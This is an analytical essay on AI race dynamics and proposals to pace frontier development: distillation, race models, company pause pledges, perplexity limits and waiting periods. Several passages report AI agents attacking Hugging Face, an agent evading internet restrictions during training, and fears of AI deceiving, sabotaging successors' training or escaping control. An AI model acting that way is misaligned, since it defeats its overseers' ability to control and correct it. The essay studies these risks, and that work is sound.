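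A developer with only a short lead may still be hastening AGI a lot, because its rivals may be keeping up by copying it. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead. If its rivals are working independently, they will reach AGI seven months after it would have, so its withdrawal delays AGI by seven months. But if they have been copying it, they will slow down once it stops, and the delay will be longer.

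Some evidence suggests that followers depend on the leader. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes "four minute mile" effects, in which one laboratory's breakthrough shows others that something is possible, and they work hard to repeat it. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories followed with their own. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public.

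Following also takes much less computing power than leading. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how fast the computing power needed to match an existing model falls. One way of averaging the data gives a factor of 60 a year and another gives 16. Even at 16, a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power could match today's best model in a year. A reader objected that the result comes mainly from two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose makers used enormous amounts of computing power to make up for inefficient methods. Rivals could match those models with much less computing power, but they would find it harder to catch a leader that was already efficient.

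### What Chinese developers gain from American work

In December 2026 an author in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, estimated that Chinese developers were six to seven months behind the American frontier, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. The author calls this following "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader.

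Drafting includes distillation, which the American think tank CNAS (2026) defines as prompting one model and using its responses to train another. Developers often distil their own models, but a company can also distil a rival's without permission. Drafting also includes using stolen secrets, published techniques, and training data that gets cheaper a few months after the leaders first buy it.

The estimate combines Epoch's measured lag with a calculation by the Institute for Progress (IFP), another American think tank. IFP found that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that advantage should give them a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimated that the Chinese laboratories make up about 6.5 of those months by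 distilling American models without permission. That leaves a lead of about 6.5 months, close to the lag Epoch measured.

The agreement is encouraging, but several parts of the calculation are weak:

- IFP based its figure for distillation on scarce evidence, including experiments that the Chinese company DeepSeek ran with its R1 model.
- It counted only distillation, so other kinds of drafting could make the true benefit larger. The author of the ChinaTalk article suspects that they do.
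- Epoch dates models by their public release. American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, and the author would add about two months to the American lead for this. The headline figures leave those two months out.
- The 13-month figure treats computing power as almost the only thing that separates the two countries. Chinese developers might use theirs more efficiently, though the author doubts it because American laboratories can run more experiments.
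- Chinese companies and their government would probably change their plans if they had nobody to follow. A calculation based on how they behave now cannot allow for that.

Distillation may also be getting harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them, and a Chinese grey market resells access to Claude. A company can hide a model's reasoning, but it cannot easily hide the code the model writes for customers or the steps it takes. In September, Anthropic accused Alibaba of a campaign of 151 million exchanges that targeted software engineering and long tasks. If distillation works best in programming, it helps followers most with the skill that could automate AI research.

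If the estimate is roughly right, an American halt would delay AGI even if Chinese developers carried on. Suppose every American developer stopped two years before it would have reached AGI. Chinese developers would start 6.5 months behind, and their lag would grow towards the 13 months expected if they worked alone, so AGI would come between 6.5 and 13 months later. The ChinaTalk article considers a milder case, in which American companies hold back each new model for an extra six months. Chinese developers would then get new models to learn from six months later, and the gap might hardly change.

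A single American company has much less effect, since its American rivals are closer behind and have plenty of computing power. But these rivals also advance faster by following the leader's work, so one company's withdrawal would probably delay AGI by somewhat more than its lead, in addition to its effect on investment. For a company that is not in the lead, most of its effect on the date may come through investment and competition.

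### What another competitor does to safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models Bostrom's worry about extra competitors mathematically, but does not include the arrival date. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds AI first. If that team chose safety level s, its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

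A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 1, a team would mind losing to a rival as much as a disaster. When μ is large, teams differ a lot in skill, so cutting corners seldom changes who wins.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the lower safety also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens one time in n. The gain and the added risk balance when s = μ/(en). If that figure is 1 or more, teams take full precautions. More teams therefore mean less safety, because each team is less likely to win and so risks less by being reckless.

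With μ at 2 and e at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

In this example, disaster is more likely when the teams know more. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to cut corners, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind has to drop its precautions to stay ahead. If enmity, e, is reduced to 0.5, the chance of disaster with five fully informed teams falls from 67 to 45 per cent.

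Adding teams can make the race safer, however, when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. With μ (the importance of skill) at 6 and e (enmity) at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from about 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Sharing information can also make the race safer when both skill and enmity matter less. With two teams and both μ and e at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 78 per cent when each team knows only its own capability to 67 per cent when they know each other's.

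Today's laboratories know a lot about one another because they publish benchmark scores and hire from the same pool of people, so they are closest to the last row of the table. But the percentages depend on the model's assumptions. The most important is that the first team to finish decides everything, which is close to a hard takeoff. In a soft takeoff, a team that finished second could still do well, so teams would have less reason to gamble.

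The model also assumes that safety work always slows development. A reader in the discussion of *AI arms race* objected that an AI has to be safe in some respects to be useful in the real world, so developers would do some of the safety work for their own benefit. Amodei's race to the top relies on a similar hope. But the precautions that make a product reliable may not keep a superintelligence under control.

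The US and China may also have different goals for AI. Kyle Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers want to spread AI through industry and public services, and that AGI is not their goal. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) likewise finds that talk of a race oversimplifies both countries' aims. If these accounts are right, the two countries' AI programmes may be less hostile to each other than American developers assume. However, policymakers' aims do not determine what Chinese companies will build.

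The model assumes that every team follows the same strategy, so a safety-motivated laboratory does not fit easily into it. With μ at 2, a team that always took full precautions would have a one-in-eight chance of beating a single rival that took none, because it would need a capability more than one unit higher. But it would put less pressure on that rival than an ordinary competitor would. A more capable rival that knew the careful team would never cut corners could take full precautions itself and still win. The careful laboratory's entry would then do little harm to safety, provided its rivals believed that it would keep taking full precautions even when it was about to lose.

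## Whether developers will slow down when it matters

The plan to use a lead to be cautious works only if the leading laboratory is willing to slow down while its rivals catch up. In September 2023 Davidson gave a talk at Anthropic about when a company should slow down. He thought that once AI could do all of a laboratory's research, AI software might improve ten times as fast as before. A decade of progress would then take a year, and in that time AI might gain extremely dangerous abilities just as the existing methods of controlling it stopped working.

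Davidson proposed that a company pause if it saw either of two warning signs before its safeguards were ready. The first was that AI had doubled the pace of software progress, so that the company achieved in 18 months what would have taken three years at the rate of 2020 to 2023. Surveys and controlled trials with its staff could confirm that AI was the cause. The second was that AI could complete a wide range of difficult research tasks on its own. Davidson expected progress to accelerate gradually, which would let a company notice the doubling in time, but he included the second sign in case a single new model caused a sudden jump.

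His safeguards would require an outside body to approve a company's riskiest decisions. The company would need security that could stop a foreign government from stealing its models, and monitoring that could stop a misaligned AI from sabotaging the training of its successors. Each company would also state how fast it could safely advance, so that others could criticise its estimate.

Davidson wanted outside approval partly because software progress is hard to see. In 2023 Anthropic could roughly predict OpenAI's progress from the number of chips OpenAI expected to get, but it could not see whether OpenAI had found a better algorithm. If Anthropic merely suspected that OpenAI was about to pull ahead, it might become less cautious, and OpenAI might do the same.

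METR's finding on well-specified tasks suggests Anthropic may have reached the doubling by October 2026, though METR used a later baseline than Davidson. Not all of the safeguards Davidson proposed were in place. Outside evaluators were starting to work inside Anthropic but could not veto a training run, and the company was still strengthening its security in November. If METR's finding counts as a doubling, Davidson's rule called for a pause.

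### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic once made a promise much like Davidson's rule. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safeguards to its models' capabilities, included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

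Developers may not pause because they fear that a less careful rival would take their place. According to the news summary *What's Happening Now*, Anthropic instead committed to transparency and to matching its rivals' safety efforts, which left it "significantly less constrained than before". The newsletter Transformer titled its article on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*.

The new condition fits the theory that a laboratory should use its lead to be careful, since only a leader has time to spare. But the leading American companies are so close together that any of them can nearly always say its lead is too small. If every developer adopted the condition, none would have to pause in a close race, however dangerous their models became. Matching rivals' safety efforts does not solve this, because it only requires Anthropic to be as careful as they are.

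### Asking for a brake

Before the current race began, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers could agree to limit the growth of frontier capabilities to a certain rate per year. By 2026, nobody had built the means to do this.

In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. Anthropic also called for a global mechanism that could slow or pause AI development, loosely modelled on intermediate-range missile treaties. According to Scientific American, the company said all the leading laboratories would have to take part and be able to show credibly that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine he did not think the call was genuine. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, mocked the company for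 issuing such warnings and then racing ahead.

The following month, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the letter that asked the American government to support work on tools for pacing AI. They wrote that the world might need "the option to buy time", but that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A comment Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* distinguishes pacing from a pause, comparing a pause to braking a car and pacing to not fitting the car with a rocket engine unless the driver can turn it off.

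Many of the signatories were senior staff, including Amodei, two of OpenAI's most senior researchers, Meta's chief scientist and Google's head of AI safety and alignment. Some of them could have slowed their own companies' work without waiting for a government, but the letter did not commit them to doing so. John Schulman, by then chief scientist at the start-up Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter helped to establish common knowledge that developers might need to coordinate. Such common knowledge is useful if each company would slow down only when it knew that the others would too. Schulman also wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms themselves.

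### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI slowed down that August, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face and early tests had suggested that its next model, Astra, might be critically dangerous in cybersecurity. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) on models it was preparing to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold but continued smaller ones, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. The company used the time to secure its research systems, expand its monitoring and test its defences by attacking them. It restarted the large run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the hold, according to its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026).

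In September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reported that an agent had got round restrictions during a training run. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had also stopped a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive.

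These pauses are evidence that a leading developer will interrupt valuable work after its systems misbehave. They are weaker evidence of what it would do if a model looked safe but nobody could confirm that it was, which is the more likely situation if an AI learns to hide its faults. The pauses were also short enough for OpenAI to stay at the frontier.

### Amodei's first essay and his rivals' replies

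By early September several people at OpenAI were discussing a wider slowdown. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted voluntary slowdowns to become "commonplace" until the industry had safety standards. Altman told staff that OpenAI might slow down with other laboratories, but that some of them might refuse, according to The Business Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026).

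Amodei published his own proposal on 12 September. He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. He said AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within six to twelve months a swarm as badly behaved as OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the whole internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He thought developers could greatly reduce the risk if they gained "even an extra year or two" and used it for alignment.

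He wanted companies to admit outside evaluators. He also wanted democratic countries and their companies to agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments to seek an agreement with China. Anthropic committed only to admitting evaluators. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman, Musk and Hassabis all expressed support, and Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too.

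Altman also said that OpenAI's earlier safety policies had focused on finished models, but that the company now prepared a "safety case", an explicit argument that the work is safe, before any large reinforcement-learning run that it expected to make a model much more capable. He accepted that such steps would slow progress, but added that "pacing" did not mean "stopping", according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. Both companies continued to release more advanced models that autumn, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

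### Limits set by perplexity

On 22 November, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki proposed basing a speed limit on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a test text one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. If the text has N tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token, the log-perplexity is L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ and the perplexity is e^L. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

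OpenAI tests its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it keeps out of their training. Assuming that it uses natural logarithms, each score implies a typical probability (a geometric average) for the correct token:

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI saw at about this level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
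| 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing questions in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% | Not yet known |

Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities came with these seemingly small gains in prediction. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when a model at about 0.76 suddenly began to solve important ones. He thinks AI research could see a similar breakthrough "as soon as 2027". According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, and admits that OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

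He therefore wants developers to agree on a perplexity score that none of them will pass until they can monitor AI better. One possible milestone is a replacement for reading a model's written reasoning, a method he expects to become less reliable. Unlike a limit on computing power, a limit on perplexity would also cover progress from better algorithms, the kind that automated research could speed up most.

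Mint's *Explained* lists four faults that Pachocki admits in the measure. Companies use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task that people care about. It misses improvements made after a model's initial training, including the step-by-step reasoning that makes models much more capable. And nobody knows the lowest score a perfect predictor could reach, so equal drops in the score could represent much larger improvements as models approach that floor. If the floor were 0.60, for example, moving from 0.99 to 0.94 would remove about an eighth of the avoidable error, while moving from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half.

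Perplexity can miss large gains in capability. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores on OpenAI's own graph, although OpenAI built GPT-5.2 almost three years later and it could do far more. A developer that stopped at an agreed score could make similar gains without breaking the limit. This is probably why Pachocki wants to combine perplexity with other tests. Ord also suspects that the graph's shape is partly an artefact of how OpenAI measured perplexity.

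Scores from different companies can sometimes be compared. Microsoft reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, which it could compare directly with OpenAI's because it had access to the same test text and splits text into tokens the same way. Anthropic had not published its scores by early December. Mowshowitz urged it to, but noted that securities law restricts what it can say until 14 December, after its share listing.

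Pachocki did not propose a first limit or a date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters' observation that he also did not say exactly what milestone would allow developers to go past the limit, how anyone would measure it or who would check. Still, the proposal put OpenAI at a slight disadvantage, because publishing the scores gave its competitors useful information about its progress.

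Altman and Brockman took up the idea in a statement on 30 November. They proposed limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, and these limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. According to Mint's *People must remain in control of future*, they argued that even a "perfectly aligned" system might escape human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor the models.

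NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over the future. This promise is broader but vaguer than the one in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with a careful rival. The Charter suggested odds and a time frame, but Altman and Brockman did not say what would count as giving up control.

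### How a waiting period would interrupt the loop

Amodei published his second essay a few hours before that statement. He proposed that Congress regulate frontier AI through risk assessments, independent tests, outside evaluators, safety thresholds that developers must meet before going further, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He thought AI could not yet build its successor without human involvement but might soon be able to, and that no company should let it.

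Amodei's speed limit would require a company to wait before using a new model for AI research, rather than starting as soon as the model is trained. Staff could continue their research with older models while they studied the new one. If they found that it deceived people or sabotaged its work, they could correct it before it helped build its successor.

Anthropic's own 14-day wait exempts safety work. Amodei wants the law to set a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

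The cost of a wait depends on how much the new model would have helped. Suppose a company produces a model every three months, or 91 days. If all research on the next model stopped during a 90-day wait, the company would take twice as long to produce each model. But if research continues with the old model, and the new one would make it s times as fast, a wait of w days costs only w(1 − 1/s) days:

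| Wait | Time per model if all research stops | Models a year if all research stops | Days lost per model if the new model speeds research up by 20% | Days lost per model if it doubles the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 days | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 days | 105 days | 3.5 | 2 | 7 |
| 60 days | 151 days | 2.4 | 10 | 30 |
| 90 days | 181 days | 2.0 | 15 | 45 |

A gain of 20 per cent is probably closer to the present situation than a doubling. In that case, Anthropic's 14-day rule delays it by about nine days a year, at roughly four models a year. A 90-day wait would delay it by about two months a year.

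The rule would hold developers back much more in a runaway takeoff, which is when it would be most useful. Each improvement could feed back into the research only after the wait, so with a 90-day wait the cycle could repeat about four times a year, however fast the AI worked. With a 14-day wait, it could repeat 26 times. If each cycle doubled the speed of research, four cycles would make it 16 times as fast and 26 would make it about 67 million times as fast. Other limits would stop the growth long before that, but a 14-day wait would do little to prevent a runaway takeoff.

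Even 90 days may not be enough if each new model is a large advance, as in the earlier example of four tenfold gains in a year. The agency's ability to tell that a model is dangerous and its power to extend the wait would then matter more than the initial 90 days.

Companies might also find ways around the rule. Research that makes AI safer often makes it more capable, so a new model exempted for safety work could help build its successor. Davidson pointed out in 2023 that developers can improve a system a lot with better prompts and tools, without training it from scratch. A law that covered only newly trained models would miss those gains.

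### How much the restraint has cost

Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted to (1) protect the model better against theft and (2) improve the model's alignment. It would wait longer if it was dissatisfied with its progress by January. It moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It also suspended general releases of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse.

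There is a good case that this delay is real restraint. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month development cycle, and Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race whose American leaders are rarely more than a few months apart. He announced it eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when its new investors would presumably have preferred faster growth. Unlike OpenAI's pauses, it did not follow an attack or an escape. But outsiders cannot tell how soon the training would otherwise have started, and Amodei admitted that the smaller-scale research that continued would make up some of the lost time.

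Critics can argue that the measures are too weak to meet Amodei's own target of an extra year or two. If each model speeds research up by 20 per cent, Anthropic's 14-day rule would take about forty years to gain one extra year, and even a 90-day wait by every company would take about six. Häggström has made a similar complaint about the 14 days. In its share filing, Anthropic told investors that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". This shows that Anthropic was not promising investors a slower schedule, but it does not prove that the call was insincere, because lawyers write such sentences to protect companies from lawsuits.

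Democratic congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have introduced a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Casar would not rely on companies to judge their own safety, but someone would still have to decide which systems were too powerful.

Other critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that protect them from competition. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, argued that companies able to afford many lawyers would write the rules and then "close the club behind them", as Freedom Bunker paraphrased him. He also complained that Amodei wrote pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. That complaint is fair, because an agency that could delay any frontier model would have great power over the industry.

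Some details of Amodei's plan weigh against the charge of protectionism. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he opposes letting companies use compliance as a shield against lawsuits. A company looking mainly for protection would probably want the opposite. The waiting period would apply to models that advance the frontier, so it would slow the leaders more than the firms trying to catch up. Required audits fit the charge better, because large companies can bear the fixed costs more easily, and Anthropic could benefit from the rules even if it sincerely wants them.

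On balance, the pauses of 2026 show that companies will accept delays of weeks for safety, but not that they would give up their place at the frontier. A laboratory might have to make that much larger sacrifice if it found a serious fault in its best model when a rival was only a month behind.

### Google, antitrust law and verification

Google's behaviour shows why a careful company might hesitate to slow down. Hassabis supported pacing, and Google employees signed the July letter. But Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and one of its managers said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, according to Freedom Bunker, a partisan site that was attacking Amodei's plan. The releases meant that Google could gain customers while Anthropic held its models back. They do not by themselves show that Google was careless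 or that its research was speeding up.

Companies could agree to slow down together, but antitrust law may forbid it. Agreements between competitors to limit what they produce are legally suspect, even when made for a good reason. Amodei thinks some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need the government's support. Altman replied that companies need not wait for an exemption to start improving safety, and he is right about measures that each can take alone, such as safety cases and outside evaluators. A promise to delay a model only if a rival delays one too is legally riskier, though that kind of promise would help most in a close race.

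Such an agreement also needs verification. OpenAI complained in its November statement that it often had to make safety decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. Embedded evaluators could help verify a waiting period by checking which models a company was using for research and when. A general promise to make slower progress would be harder to check, since a company can have a breakthrough without buying more chips. Both checks depend on the company's honesty about what it shows the evaluators, unless a law gives them a right to see everything.

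### China and the American government

A slowdown limited to the United States would shrink its lead. The following estimates assume that Chinese developers are 6.5 months behind and keep their present pace. If a 90-day wait delayed American companies by 15 days per model, the lead would last nearly four years. If the wait stopped all their research on the next model, it would last about 13 months. These figures probably overstate the danger, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would slow down too. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months, and wants to protect it with tighter chip controls and stronger defences against the theft and copying of models.

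Those measures make an agreement with China harder to reach. In a passage Alberto quotes, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's first essay as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The two governments have agreed to set up a hotline for AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but it does not limit what either country builds.

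In September, President Trump rejected calls for a slowdown, saying the United States had to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI, wins", Business Today's *No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness* reported. His administration has since backed outside evaluators through its voluntary accord with AI companies, so it does not oppose all oversight. But Amodei believes only a law can make every company comply. For Amodei's speed limit to become federal law, Congress would have to pass it and then get Trump's signature or override his veto.
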